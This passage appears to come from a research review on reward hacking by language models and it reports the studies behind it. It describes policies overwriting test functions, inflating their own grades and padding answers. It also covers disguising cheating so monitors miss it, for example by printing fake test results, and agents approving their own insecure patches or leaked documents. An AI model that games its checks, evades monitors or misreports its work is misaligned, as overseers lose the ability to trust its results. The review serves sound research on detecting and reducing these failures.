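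A judge's errors about a whole type of question spread much further. One judge accepted only answers it rated more than 98% likely to be right. The 750 training questions included 17 about the capitals of former states, such as the Ottoman Empire. Llama 3.1 8B answered 12 of them correctly, but the judge rejected 11 of those answers. After training, Llama refused to name 98% of the 187 former capitals it could name before training, none of which had been in the training questions. Training had not erased the knowledge, because Llama gave the right capital 94% of the time when the researchers blocked the words it used to refuse.

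To check the cause, Yue and Vance copied another judge's verdicts and changed only the 12 about former capitals. Llama refused to answer 31% of the questions about capitals it had known when none of the 12 answers were rejected, 85% when four were rejected, and 97% when all 12 were. The problem was not visible in Llama's overall accuracy or refusal rate, because it refused other kinds of question less often. A majority vote of five judges caused nearly the same loss, since the judges tended to reject the same answers.

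The form of an answer also carried over. In all eight runs that tested this, graders that accepted long answers made the policy write longer answers to new questions. That may be why the exploits in the other studies work on so many questions. Unlike a particular wrong fact, a punctuation mark, an invented policy or a note of self-praise can appear in an answer to almost any question.

### Judges that look for cheating

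Developers can also use a judge during training as a monitor that triggers a penalty when it detects cheating. This can train the policy to stop cheating, but it can also train it to cheat in ways that the monitor misses. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* tested this with Qwen3-4B on programming problems. The policy could earn the reward for a correct solution by overwriting the function that ran the tests. It learned to do so without seeding or prompting, and in most runs it still did so when a much larger judge, Qwen3 235B, monitored its answers.

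The monitor changed how the cheating looked. The share of cheating answers with a block of explanation after the code rose from 5% without the monitor to 29% with it. The share that printed labelled test results, which made the replaced tests look genuine, rose from 5% to 21%. The judge was less accurate on answers with these features, but the correlations were very weak, so no single feature explains much of the evasion.

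The monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicted its success. The researchers built artificial monitors that were given the correct verdict but randomly returned the wrong one 10% or 30% of the time. These did as well as or better than real monitors of similar or higher accuracy, because the policy had no pattern of errors to exploit. Evasion also worked on other judges. Accuracy fell by 43% for the judge used in training and by 30% to 34% for three judges the policy had never faced.

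Several changes helped:

- More capable judges lost less accuracy during training. With GLM 5.1 as the monitor, the policy ended up solving 19.4% of the test problems, compared with 12.7% with Qwen3 235B. Having the judge reason first helped Qwen3 but made GLM worse.
- Easier training problems gave the policy more chances to earn reward honestly. Without a monitor, it learned to cheat in 60% of runs on the easy set and in every run on the hard set. This fits the result of Lyu and colleagues, although cheating also began about 70 steps later on the easy set, and the researchers extended only the easy runs to check whether they had merely delayed it.
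- A lower threshold for raising an alarm caught more cheating, at the cost of more false alarms. Light or rare penalties did nothing to stop it.
- Some monitors were probes, small classifiers that read the policy's internal activity instead of its text. Discarding the answers they flagged, instead of penalising them, kept the policy from learning to disguise that activity, though it could still cheat in ways the probe had never recognised. Discarding answers brought no benefit when the monitor was a judge.

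The researchers then combined a more capable judge, a lower threshold and easier problems in two other settings. In medical conversations, where the policy cheated by agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis, cheating fell by 23 percentage points compared with no monitor, with no loss of performance. In biography writing, where the policy cheated by padding the text with invented facts, it fell by 86 points. The researchers still concluded that no method fully removed reward hacking without some effect on performance, and all their results come from one small policy.

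A policy in training adapts to a judge through repeated scoring, but agents can also investigate the scoring process. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by the evaluator METR (2026), examined an attack by OpenAI agents on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face and found that the agents' main aim seemed to be learning how the scorer worked, not stealing the answers.

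## What changes when a model is trained on its own verdicts?

When a separate judge supplies the reward, training changes the policy but usually not the judge. Training a model on its own verdicts changes how it judges as well, unless its developer freezes a copy to do the judging. The model's reward can rise because its answers improve, because its wrong answers become harder to detect, or because it judges more leniently.

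How easily this happens depends on how the verdict reaches the training algorithm. In a self-grading loop, the model writes an answer and then a grade, which is used as the reward. Training can reinforce a high grade directly, whatever the answer. In a self-play loop, the model writes several answers and judges each one under a separate prompt. The algorithm then reinforces the accepted answers, not the verdicts, so the policy has to write something that the judge will accept.

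### When the grade is the reward

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) studies the loop in which a model is trained on its own grades. Wireheading means gaining reward by controlling how it is measured instead of doing the task. The term comes from experiments in which rats compulsively stimulated themselves through electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres.

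Their formal result assumes rewards between 0 and 1 and a model that acts over many rounds. In every round, the model can take an action that earns the full reward of 1, such as giving itself the top grade. Doing the task and grading it honestly earns at most r on average, where r is less than 1. Each later round counts for less by a factor γ. A model that always inflates its grade collects

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − γ),

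which is the most that any policy can earn. A model that is honest for one round and earns the maximum from then on collects at most

r + γ ÷ (1 − γ).

Inflating the grade is therefore better by at least 1 − r. If honest work earns a reward of 0.2, the model gives up at least 0.8 in each honest round, however much weight it gives to future rewards. The incentive to inflate is strongest for a model that is bad at the task, and it disappears only if honest work already earns the maximum reward. The result describes the best possible policy, which training might not find.

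To see what training does find, Africa and Ting compared three arms.

| Arm | Does the model grade itself? | What sets the reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No | An external check |
| Honest | Yes | An external check |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade |

Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral-7B were trained for 500 rounds on three tasks: classifying film reviews as positive or negative, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarising news articles in one sentence. The external check for summaries was ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a reference summary.

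Grade inflation is the average grade minus the average accuracy under the external check. In the Selfgrade arm, it reached about 0.92 on summaries, compared with about 0.20 on film reviews. Llama's reward for summaries rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy was about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the Control arm, so it had largely stopped doing the task as well as overstating its results. Mistral inflated its grades in arithmetic but still got about 75% of the sums right, so a model can learn a task while inflating its grades.

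In the Honest arm, where grades had no effect on the reward, inflation was still about 0.55 on summaries but near zero or negative on the other two tasks. The link between grade and reward therefore accounts for about 0.37 of the 0.92. Africa and Ting attribute the remainder to ordinary overconfidence. Some of it may also come from the scale, because a good summary can share few words with the reference and get a low ROUGE score. The Honest arm also didn't train the models to grade accurately, because the algorithm reinforced whatever grade accompanied a good answer.

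Africa and Ting warn that a more capable model might inflate its grades even without a reward for doing so, for example to influence whether its developer deploys it. Their experiment did not test this.

### Training towards accepted answers

Zhou studied the self-play loop with Qwen3-4B, which accepted most of its own wrong answers to grade-school problems even before this training. Each round had three steps:

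1. The model wrote four answers to each of 128 training questions.
2. The same model scored each answer from 0 to 1 without seeing the correct one. A score of at least 0.5 counted as acceptance.
3. When the model had accepted some answers to a question and rejected others, an accepted answer and a rejected one formed a preference pair for DPO training.

Zhou ran two rounds and repeated the experiment with three random seeds. A hidden check measured true accuracy on 1,319 test questions outside the training set, again by exact match with the known solution.

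The judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed near 20%. In longer runs of five rounds, the pass rate stayed around 90% and accuracy did not change significantly.

### Where the gap comes from

The gap between the pass rate and the accuracy follows from the earlier formula for the pass rate. Let FPR be the judge's false-positive rate and FNR its false-negative rate, the share of correct answers it rejects, so that its true-positive rate is 1 − FNR. Subtracting the accuracy from the pass rate then gives

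gap = (1 − accuracy) × FPR − accuracy × FNR.

Before training, accuracy was 0.209, FPR 0.651 and FNR about 0.036. This gives a gap of 0.791 × 0.651 − 0.209 × 0.036, or about 0.507, which matches the measured difference between pass rate and accuracy. In the run that Zhou reports in most detail, FPR rose to 0.906, FNR barely moved and accuracy was 0.202, so the calculated gap was about 0.716. The average gap over the three runs was slightly larger, at 0.735. False negatives hardly affect the gap because the model gave few correct answers and the judge rejected very few of them.

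Since FPR can't exceed 1, the gap can't exceed 1 − accuracy. Zhou uses this limit to predict which models are at risk. For example, a model that is right 90% of the time can have a gap of at most 10 points. The limit holds for any judge, because a pass rate can't exceed 100%, but it only works as a forecast if training doesn't reduce accuracy. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, accuracy collapsed under the weakest of the separate judges and the gap reached 98 points, although the starting accuracy had suggested a limit of 67.

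### What changed, the judge or the answers?

To test whether DPO would have raised the pass rate whatever the reward was, Zhou ran the same algorithm on the same data but rewarded exact matches with the correct solutions. Accuracy rose by 3 points, and the gap moved by less than 1 point. When the judge's verdicts decided the preferences instead, the pass rate rose by 14 points and accuracy stayed flat, so the inflation came from training on the verdicts.

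The model might also have become a more lenient judge, since training changed its weights. To check, Zhou had a frozen copy of the original model judge wrong answers the model gave before and after training. The copy's false-positive rate rose from 65% to 89% for the 4B model, from 44% to 93% for the 8B model and from 60% to 89% for the 14B model. A frozen judge can't become more lenient, so the wrong answers must have become more convincing. They also fooled judges from other model families.

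After training, the Qwen models' wrong answers that fooled the judge had a clean layout and faulty arithmetic. They were shorter than before training, so the models did not fool the judge by padding their answers.

### High accuracy and the runs that stayed clean

When Zhou let the model reason in writing before answering, it started with an accuracy of 76% to 88%, and the gap after training was only 9 to 13 points. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the model started at 89% and the judge slightly underestimated its accuracy.

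The judge could still miss many mistakes even when these gaps were small. In one run with written reasoning, it accepted 54% of wrong answers, but the gap was small because only about 16% of all answers were wrong.

Even at low accuracy, the pass rate did not always inflate. Zhou repeated the loop with Gemma 3 12B as both policy and judge, using five seeds and 256 test questions per seed. Accuracy began at 24% and did not change significantly in any run. In three runs, the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points, and the false-positive rate rose from 54% to between 75% and 82%. In the other two, the pass rate fell by 1 and 5 points, too little to distinguish from chance. Outputs also became much longer in the three inflated runs, where 40% to 44% reached the length limit, up from 14% before training. Qwen's misleading answers had become shorter, so a check on length alone would not reliably detect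 this failure.

The main experiment deliberately kept the model's accuracy low and also made judging harder by limiting the judge to 256 tokens. With a higher limit and no candidate answer to look at, the same model solved about 93% of these problems. Requiring it to commit to its own answer before judging the candidate removed nearly all the false positives. Zhou replies that low accuracy is normal at the limit of a model's ability, where developers have the most to gain from training.

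A programming experiment supports that reply. Qwen3-1.7B, reasoning freely, wrote 16 solutions to each of 120 recent problems, then used its own verdicts to pick one. Choosing from 16 solutions instead of one only raised the share of selected programs that passed hidden tests from 27% to 29%. But the gap between the share the model judged correct and the share that passed the tests grew from 20 to 59 percentage points. The model had not been trained on its verdicts, so selection alone was enough to widen the gap.

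### When the model rewards agreement with itself

In some methods, the model judges its own answers by vote, without a judge prompt. It answers each problem many times, and training treats the most common answer as correct and rewards every answer that matches it.

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B this way, with 32 answers per problem. On two of their three training sets, the model's best accuracy on new problems was roughly the same as when it was trained with correct answers. On the third, which had about 17,000 problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply as the reward jumped. The collapsed model wrote a nearly random string of tokens followed by almost the same final answer to every question.

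The collapsed policy earned the maximum reward because the reward depends only on agreement. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that answers 0 to every mathematics problem, so its answers always agree. Shafayat and colleagues could keep the gains by stopping training at the peak, but they needed a small set of problems with known answers to find it.

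*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) reports the same rise and fall with Qwen3-1.7B-Base. The most stable settings delayed the collapse to around step 1,000 but didn't prevent it. *Co-RL* (2026) also reports that prolonged training on majority votes ends in collapse. *Co-rewarding* (2025) found a sharp decline in three Qwen models, but the vote stayed accurate when training also used rephrased versions of the questions.

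He and colleagues explain the collapse as sharpening, in which training makes the model's most likely answers even more likely. Suppose a model's most common answer to a problem is 12, which it gives 40% of the time, and each round of training doubles the odds of that answer. Its share rises to 57%, then 73%, then 84%, whether or not 12 is correct. They proved that the share approaches 100% if the most common answer stays the same. When they trained a model on 25 problems one at a time, using a related reward for confidence, its answer switched between right and wrong on only three.

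### Why more problems can make it worse

Sharpening alone would leave the model with a different fixed answer to each problem. Sharpening doesn't explain why a collapsed model gives the same answer to every problem, or why the size of the training set matters. He et al. found that training on 32 or 128 problems remained stable for 600 steps, while training on 512 or more led to collapse.

*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) offers an explanation based on parameters that affect every problem, such as those behind a general tendency to output a particular number. Training updates these shared parameters at every step, but it updates the part of the model specific to one problem only when it reaches that problem, so each problem settles more slowly in a larger set. If the problems stay undecided long enough, a small shared tendency can grow until it overrides their separate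 answers.

In Ding's simplified model, each problem has two possible answers and three votes. If the favourite answer has probability p, training moves the problem towards it at a speed proportional to

F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1).

Collapse begins when the number of problems exceeds roughly

ln(1/δ) ÷ [λ² × ln(F\* ÷ F)],

where δ is the size of the initial random tilt, λ is the strength of the shared influence and F\* is the largest possible value of F, about 0.096. With λ = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, a model that starts with 62% confidence in its favourite answers collapses above about 900 problems. At 73% confidence, the number is about 8,000. Above 79%, a small shared tilt shrinks instead of growing, so the simplified model doesn't collapse.

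Ding also tested the mechanism in a small Transformer, the type of network behind language models. Removing the shared direction prevented collapse, and restoring it brought the collapse back. The theory ranked runs by risk, but it predicted individual outcomes no better than a rule that always predicts collapse. These results are good evidence for the mechanism, but developers can't yet use the theory to calculate a safe number of problems for a full-sized model.

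### Wrong votes that still teach something

Training on majority-vote answers often helps before it fails, even when many of the votes are wrong. When He and colleagues trained on 32 problems for which nearly all the majority answers were wrong, results on two other mathematics tests still improved.

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, argue that the direction of the errors matters more than their number. Each training step combines updates from a batch of problems, and less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to a problem comes from that problem's own update. If the errors on different problems push the model in unrelated directions, they largely cancel out.

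In the first training batch of Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong on 76 problems, but the combined update still increased the expected true reward on 82% of them. Wilson and colleagues also compared the direction of updates based on votes with the direction of updates based on correct answers in five models. The cosine between the two directions, which is 1 when they are the same and 0 when they are unrelated, was about 1 in every model after correction for sampling noise.

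They then deliberately reversed some of the correct labels. Reversing 20% at random left the cosine at about 1. Reversing the same share by a rule that penalised long correct answers and rewarded short wrong ones reduced it to 0.29. Reversing 31% by that rule reduced it to −0.13, so the update pointed slightly away from the right direction. A judge with a consistent weakness, such as favouring tidy layouts, also makes errors that share a direction. However, the update from a learned reward model, which also has consistent preferences, had a cosine of 0.98. A reward can therefore produce an update in nearly the right direction at first, and the policy can still learn to exploit that reward later.

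After 20 steps of training on votes, the model's majority answer was correct for 77.2% of the problems in MATH-500, up from 74.7%. When the reward was based on correct answers instead, the figure was 84.5%. The accuracy of single answers rose by 24 points with votes and 26 with correct answers. Training on votes had mainly taught the model to give its majority answer on the first attempt.

These findings lead to conflicting advice about data. Wilson and colleagues recommend fresh, varied problems to keep errors from accumulating, while He and colleagues found small sets were the safest. The difference probably comes from the length of training. Wilson and colleagues analysed only about 20 steps and found errors were already adding up slightly faster than expected by chance. For runs of hundreds of steps, the evidence supports using a small set or stopping early.

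### The case for self-reward

The argument for self-reward is that checking an answer can be easier than finding it. Simonds, Lopez and colleagues tested this in *Self Rewarding Self Improving* (2025) with reinforcement learning from self reward (RLSR). The policy was Qwen2.5 7B, and the judge was a frozen copy that saw only the text inside the answer tags.

One task was Countdown, in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. Finding a combination may take many attempts, but checking one takes a line of arithmetic. The researchers tried four judge prompts, and at first the judge rejected nearly all wrong answers under each. The policy then learned to fool the judge under three of them. Under the fourth, which was the most explicit, the policy improved by about 20%, as much as one rewarded by a program that checked the arithmetic. Self-reward worked with that prompt, but the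 researchers needed the same program to find out which prompts had failed.

On simple integration problems, the judge had false-positive and false-negative rates of about 10% each, and the model's accuracy was about 54% once the researchers allowed for formatting errors. The gap formula then gives 0.46 × 0.10 − 0.54 × 0.10, or about −0.01, so the judge's pass rate was close to the true accuracy. The policy kept improving despite the judge's errors, although the false-positive rate rose gradually during training.

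In another experiment, the model also supplied its own practice problems, about 9,000 variants of integration questions. It scored 43% on a qualifying exam for the MIT Integration Bee, which Simonds and colleagues report as an 8% improvement. GPT-4o scored 42%, but the exam has only 20 problems, so the difference between the two models means little.

He and colleagues obtained a similar result on Countdown with newer models. The judge's accuracy dropped around step 200, as the policy began to exploit it, and then recovered while true performance kept rising. An instruction-tuned Qwen3-1.7B improved from just over 60% to over 80% with either of two judge prompts. The base version succeeded with only one of them.

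Zhang and colleagues rewarded the reasoning as well as the final answer. Their method, CoVo, favours answers whose intermediate steps point consistently towards the same conclusion. Llama 3.2 3B reached 51.2% on MATH-500 with CoVo and 51.8% when trained with correct answers. The comparison covers the finished models, so it doesn't show whether CoVo's performance would last through much longer training.

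### What separates the successes from the failures?

Zhou proposes a risk score for self-play that multiplies the judge's starting false-positive rate by the share of answers that are wrong. The product is the share of all answers that would earn a false reward, similar to the exposure measure Lyu and colleagues used for individual flaws. The score was about 0.05 on the integration problems in RLSR and 0.51 for Qwen3-4B without written reasoning, which fits their opposite outcomes.

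The score is less useful for closer comparisons. The table shows Zhou's results for four sizes of Qwen3 on a subset of 128 test questions, with the risk scores calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Starting accuracy | Starting false-positive rate | Risk score | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 18% | 67% | 0.55 | 64 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 31% | 65% | 0.45 | 61 points |
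| Qwen3-8B | 32% | 44% | 0.30 | 62 points |
| Qwen3-14B | 42% | 61% | 0.35 | 53 points |

The 8B model had the lowest risk score but the second-largest gap. It began as the strictest judge of the four, but training still produced answers that it accepted. The same happened with three of the four RLSR prompts, so a low starting error rate offers only limited protection. The hidden check has to continue throughout training, because the judge's scores keep rising in both good and bad runs. In *LaSeR* (2025), the model's score for its own work is never the only signal, because training also pushes that score to match a verifier's reward.

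The task seems to matter more. In the clearest successes, the judge could confirm an answer with a short, definite calculation, such as evaluating a Countdown expression or differentiating a proposed integral. Summaries can't be checked this way, and Africa and Ting found the most inflation on summarization. But an easy check helps only if the judge carries it out. Zhou's judge could have redone the arithmetic in grade-school problems, yet it approved most of the wrong answers it saw.

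Success also depends on what the model learned before self-reward began. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen and Llama models trained with scarce data, noisy rewards or rewards derived from their own outputs. The Qwen models, which had seen far more mathematics in pretraining, improved on new mathematics and science problems in all three settings. The Llama models quickly reached high training rewards but improved much less on new problems, and their written reasoning often did not support their answers.

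Much of the evidence for self-reward comes from Qwen models, which makes it harder to interpret. Wilson and colleagues note that Qwen models can improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) warns that some gains from rewarding confidence may reflect test questions that were already in the training data. Rahman and colleagues provide some evidence from another model family. After further pretraining on mathematics and fine-tuning on worked reasoning, Llama 3.2 3B also improved under all three kinds of weak supervision. Fine-tuning on final solutions alone did not have this effect.

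## Can an agent judge its own actions while it is at work?

An agent's weights stay fixed while it works, so a bad session can't make it a worse judge in the next one. Within a session, however, everything the agent has read and written becomes input to its next response, including any response in which it judges its own work. A single misleading file can therefore lead the agent to take a bad action and then make it more likely to approve that action.

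### From a planted comment to an approved patch

In the patch experiment by Khullar and colleagues, planted comments in places like function descriptions and to-do notes steered the agent towards known weaknesses, such as running unchecked text as a system command or building a database query from raw user input. The agent then had to decide whether to approve its own patch.

In a real session, the comment would probably still be in the conversation at that point, so it could influence the verdict directly. The agent may also have adopted the advice as its own. *XYEval* (2026), a test of how agents respond to bad suggestions from users, found that agents often restated a suggestion as their own hypothesis. They used phrases such as "I think" more than twice as often when the user's advice was misleading. A judge who reads such a restatement in the conversation has less reason to suspect that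 the idea came from outside.

McCauley and Schulz (2025) reported in *Same Model, Different Hat* that a safety judge built on the actor's type of model was misled along with the actor.

The harm from a wrong approval depends on what the approval allows. According to *Who Approved This?* (2026), Anthropic's review agents comment on nearly every internal pull request but don't approve any, while GitHub's reviewing agent can approve pull requests.

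### One action in three places

Khullar and colleagues use the term self-attribution bias for a model's tendency to rate an action as safer or more correct when the conversation implies that the model took it. They tested ten models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, varying only where the action appeared in the conversation.

One experiment used ordinary bug reports with no planted comments. The models wrote patches and rated their correctness, and the projects' own tests determined which patches worked. The table shows how well GPT-5's ratings separated its working patches from its failing ones.

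| Format | Where the patch appears | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh context | In the user's message, in a new conversation | 0.99 |
| Previous turn | In the model's own earlier turn | 0.92 |
| Same turn | In the response that also contains the rating | 0.89 |

The paper uses the term AUROC, another name for AUC. At an AUROC of 0.99, a failing patch scores higher than a working one in about 1 of every 100 random pairs, compared with about 11 at 0.89.

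GPT-5 raised its ratings of failing patches more than those of working ones, so a developer can't fully correct the bias by raising the approval threshold. That would have worked if every rating had risen by two points, which would have left the AUC unchanged. The bias also appeared without a planted comment to mislead the models.

The fivefold rise in approvals came from the experiment with insecure patches, where approval rose most in the previous-turn format. Because it is a ratio from one setting, it does not measure how often coding agents approve bad patches.

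Some individual ratings changed much more than the averages. In a simulated office, agents under pressure could send confidential documents to outsiders. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated such a disclosure 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh context, but 0 when the conversation showed that it had sent the documents itself. Reversals in the opposite direction were five to ten times less common. *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, an earlier version of the work, reports that models forced to click a phishing link rated the click as 20% less risky than when they judged it in isolation.

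### Why stating the author has little effect

Putting the insecure patches in a model's own turn lowered its risk ratings much more than telling it that it had written them. Khullar and colleagues tested the second approach in a fresh context, telling each model that it had written the patch, that another model had, or nothing about who wrote it. Each model's average ratings in these three conditions usually stayed within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale.

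They suggest that producing an action works like a commitment that biases later judgment, but they leave the mechanism to future work. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, describe a mechanism that might contribute. They gave five chat models answers to the same 20 prompts, some written by the model itself and some by the others. As each model read an answer, they measured the entropy of its next-token predictions, which is high when probability is spread over many tokens and low when it is concentrated on a few. Every model had the lowest entropy on its own text. For Llama 3.1 70B, the effect was strongest when the text appeared in the assistant's turn, and the version with only pretraining did not show it. The effect was almost absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion.

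Asvin G. and Lindsey trace part of this to an internal signal of surprise. A model's own text contains tokens it was likely to choose, so the text registers as unsurprising, which makes the model's next predictions more confident. A sentence about authorship doesn't make the patch more predictable or move it into the assistant's turn. The models could also report whether someone had inserted text into their response, but through a different internal mechanism. The separate mechanisms could explain why a label and a place in the conversation have different effects. However, the study measured predictions rather than verdicts, so it doesn't show that low surprise makes a judge lenient.

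*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models can tell intended from unintended output by comparing the text with their internal record of what they had meant to write. A judge in a fresh context does not have that record.

Labels that say who produced an answer can still affect a judge's scores when there is no right answer. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) asked ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, to choose 20 story elements from a list of 200. The models then rated their own selections and each other's. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score by an average of 0.43 points on a seven-point scale, compared with labelling it as another language model's. The true author made no significant difference to the score.

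The two effects are similar in size, although this result seems to contradict Khullar and colleagues. A shift of 0.43 is about 7% of the range of a seven-point scale, and half a point is about 5% of a ten-point scale. Chae and colleagues also found that the "own" label doesn't always raise scores. When they repeated the test with research proposals, it raised the overall score by 0.2 points out of 10 but lowered the feasibility score by 0.12.

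### Why tests on other models' work miss the problem

Developers often test a judge on a fixed set of actions from other models or from people. Such a set is easy to reuse, but it can hide self-attribution bias. Claude Sonnet 4 judged GPT-5's patches with an AUC of 0.99 even in the two formats that made the patches look like its own work. A developer who tested the same-turn format this way would conclude that it was safe and might set an approval threshold that lets through too many of the agent's own bad patches.

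That comparison changes which model is judging as well as whether it is judging its own work. But Khullar and colleagues also tested many other pairings of judge and author, and ratings usually rose most when the two were the same model. In a discussion of the paper, they added that models showed little leniency towards their own patches in a fresh context. The leniency therefore came mainly when a model judged its own work in a conversation that presented the work as its own.

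The result also counts against the simpler explanation that the wording of the self-review prompts alone invites higher scores. If that were the cause, the same prompts should have raised the ratings of other models' patches by as much.

The pattern has exceptions. Some of the computer-use tests supplied ready-made actions, such as responses to scam emails, and the models still rated these actions as less risky when the conversation presented them as the models' own. Results for ready-made essays were mixed, with seven of the ten models judging an essay more harshly, on average, when the conversation presented it as their own.

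### More reasoning or a new conversation

Khullar and colleagues varied how many tokens Claude Sonnet 4 could use for hidden reasoning before it rated the security risk of its patches. Longer reasoning weakened the bias in some cases but not consistently. They suggest this may happen because long reasoning makes the conversation less like the one in which the model would have produced the action.

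Khullar and colleagues propose copying the action and the record of the work into a new conversation and asking for the verdict there. A follow-up question in the old conversation is simpler and needs less computation, because the system can reuse what it computed for the earlier text. They advise developers who use follow-up questions anyway to test them on the model's own live output.

Their experiments were short and simple, and did not cover long sessions with many turns or agents that compress a long history into a summary. They also had few chances to observe models taking very harmful actions of their own accord, so the size of the bias in such cases is uncertain. In the same-turn tests, the models that wrote the actions had not also been asked to rate them, which may have made the bias look smaller than it would be in practice.

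Two other studies from 2026 make the benefit of a fresh context less certain. For *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts, then added five errors to each. Reviews in a new session scored 28.6% on F1, a measure that combines the share of errors found with the share of reported errors that were real. A single review in the original session scored 27.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. A second review in the original session scored 21.7%, significantly worse than the fresh review.

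The study is small, and Song excluded one run because its records could not be verified. It also may not have tested the bias fully, because Song added the errors after the model had written each piece. The reviewer was therefore looking for someone else's mistakes in its own work, whereas self-attribution bias was strongest when models judged mistakes they had made themselves. Song also cites an earlier study in which 14 open models without reasoning failed, on average, to correct 64.5% of errors in their own output, even though they could correct the same errors in text from outside.

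*Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (Guey and Bougault, 2026) found no sign that models defend their own drafts. Four mid-tier models wrote text that broke a simple rule, such as using only capital letters. A program found an edit that fixed the problem, and the model that wrote the draft had to accept or reject it in the original conversation. Models rejected 15.3% of these good edits to their own drafts, compared with 20.4% when a different model judged the edits in a fresh conversation. The study had only 85 drafts, too few to rule out a modest bias, and the comparison models differed widely in strictness.

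The difference between the tasks may matter. Guey and Bougault showed each model a specific correction to a rule that was easy to check, while Khullar and colleagues asked for an overall verdict, so the judge had to find the fault itself. A coding agent reviewing its own patch usually has to do the same.

### Does a model prefer its own text?

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour the text it wrote when comparing it with others. It differs from self-attribution bias, which changes the verdict on a single action even though the action is the same. A new conversation can remove self-attribution bias, but self-preference could remain because the text keeps its style.

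*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reviews two explanations, both proposed in 2024, for why models favour their own text. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found that models better at recognising their own summaries also preferred them more strongly. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri found that judges gave higher scores to text that was more predictable to them, whoever had written it. On the second account, a model favours its own text because the text is familiar, and it doesn't need to recognise the text as its own.

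Models are often poor at identifying their own text when asked. *Know Thyself?* (2025) asked ten models which of them had written a passage, and their accuracy was close to the 10% expected from guessing. This makes deliberate favouritism less likely as a general explanation, although a model could still respond to familiar text without being able to name its author.

A model's preference for its own answer is justified when that answer is better. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) separated justified from unjustified preference by using mathematics, factual questions and programming tasks, where they could check which answer was right. On mathematics problems where only one of two answers was correct, Qwen2.5-72B was right about 97% of the time when it chose its own. But when its own answer was wrong, it still chose it 86% of the time.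 A strong model is seldom wrong, so its judgments can be accurate on average even if it usually fails to recognize its own mistakes.

Those mistakes tend to occur on hard questions, where a judge may be unable to tell a right answer from a wrong one, whoever wrote it. To allow for this, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer and measured how often the judge chose it. They counted only the difference between the two rates as self-preference. On average, this control accounted for 89.6% of the preference that earlier methods had measured, and about half of the earlier results were no longer statistically significant.

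Models varied widely in how much more often they chose their own wrong answers than other models' wrong answers. On the factual questions, Llama 3.1 8B chose its own 35.5% of the time, only 0.3 points more often than other models'. Qwen2.5-72B chose its own 62.0% of the time, 19.3 points more often, though on just 50 questions. *Verification Mirage* (2026) likewise found that, on questions about medical images, models preferred their own answers more strongly when those answers were wrong.

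Chen and colleagues found that models showed less harmful self-preference when they wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict. Roytburg and colleagues used a stricter control and found that this helped inconsistently, and that some Qwen models favoured their own outputs more.

Other controlled studies found little general self-preference. In Chae and colleagues' test without labels, self-preference disappeared after they controlled for the quality of the selections and excluded two judges that gave one of two adjacent scores in at least 81% of their ratings. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) compared answers that two outside models had rated as almost equal. Żatuchin reports that eight of its 20 judges favoured their own answers and nine favoured the other model's.

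Żatuchin also reanalysed an experiment in which five models from 2024 or earlier chose between descriptions written by people and by models. The models all strongly preferred model-written text. On product descriptions, they chose GPT-4's version 77% to 95% of the time, compared with 36% for human judges. Across all three kinds of text tested, a model's preference for its own descriptions was only 1.9 percentage points stronger than expected, which could be chance. Replacing the judge with another model would have removed little of this bias.

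When an agent checks its own work, a wrong approval matters more than its cause, but the cause affects the remedy. If the judge can't tell a right answer from a wrong one on a hard question, neither a new conversation nor another judge of the same ability will fix the error.

### Revising an essay for one's own score

The conversation can also distort verdicts gradually. In iterative self-refinement, a model writes something, criticises and scores it, and uses the criticism to revise it, often several times. Each revision is an attempt to satisfy the judge, so judge hacking can occur within one conversation even though the model's weights don't change.

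*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old models. The experiment began with 23 college application essays written by people. In each of five rounds, one instance of the model scored the essay from 1 to 10 and suggested changes, and another instance of the same model rewrote it. Three people then scored every version under the same rubric, without seeing the conversation or any other version of that essay.

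With GPT-3.5, the judge and the human raters gave similar scores to the original essays. The judge's scores then rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. Grammar and punctuation were the only areas where both the judge and the human raters saw steady improvement. For depth, detail and style, the human scores levelled off or fell.

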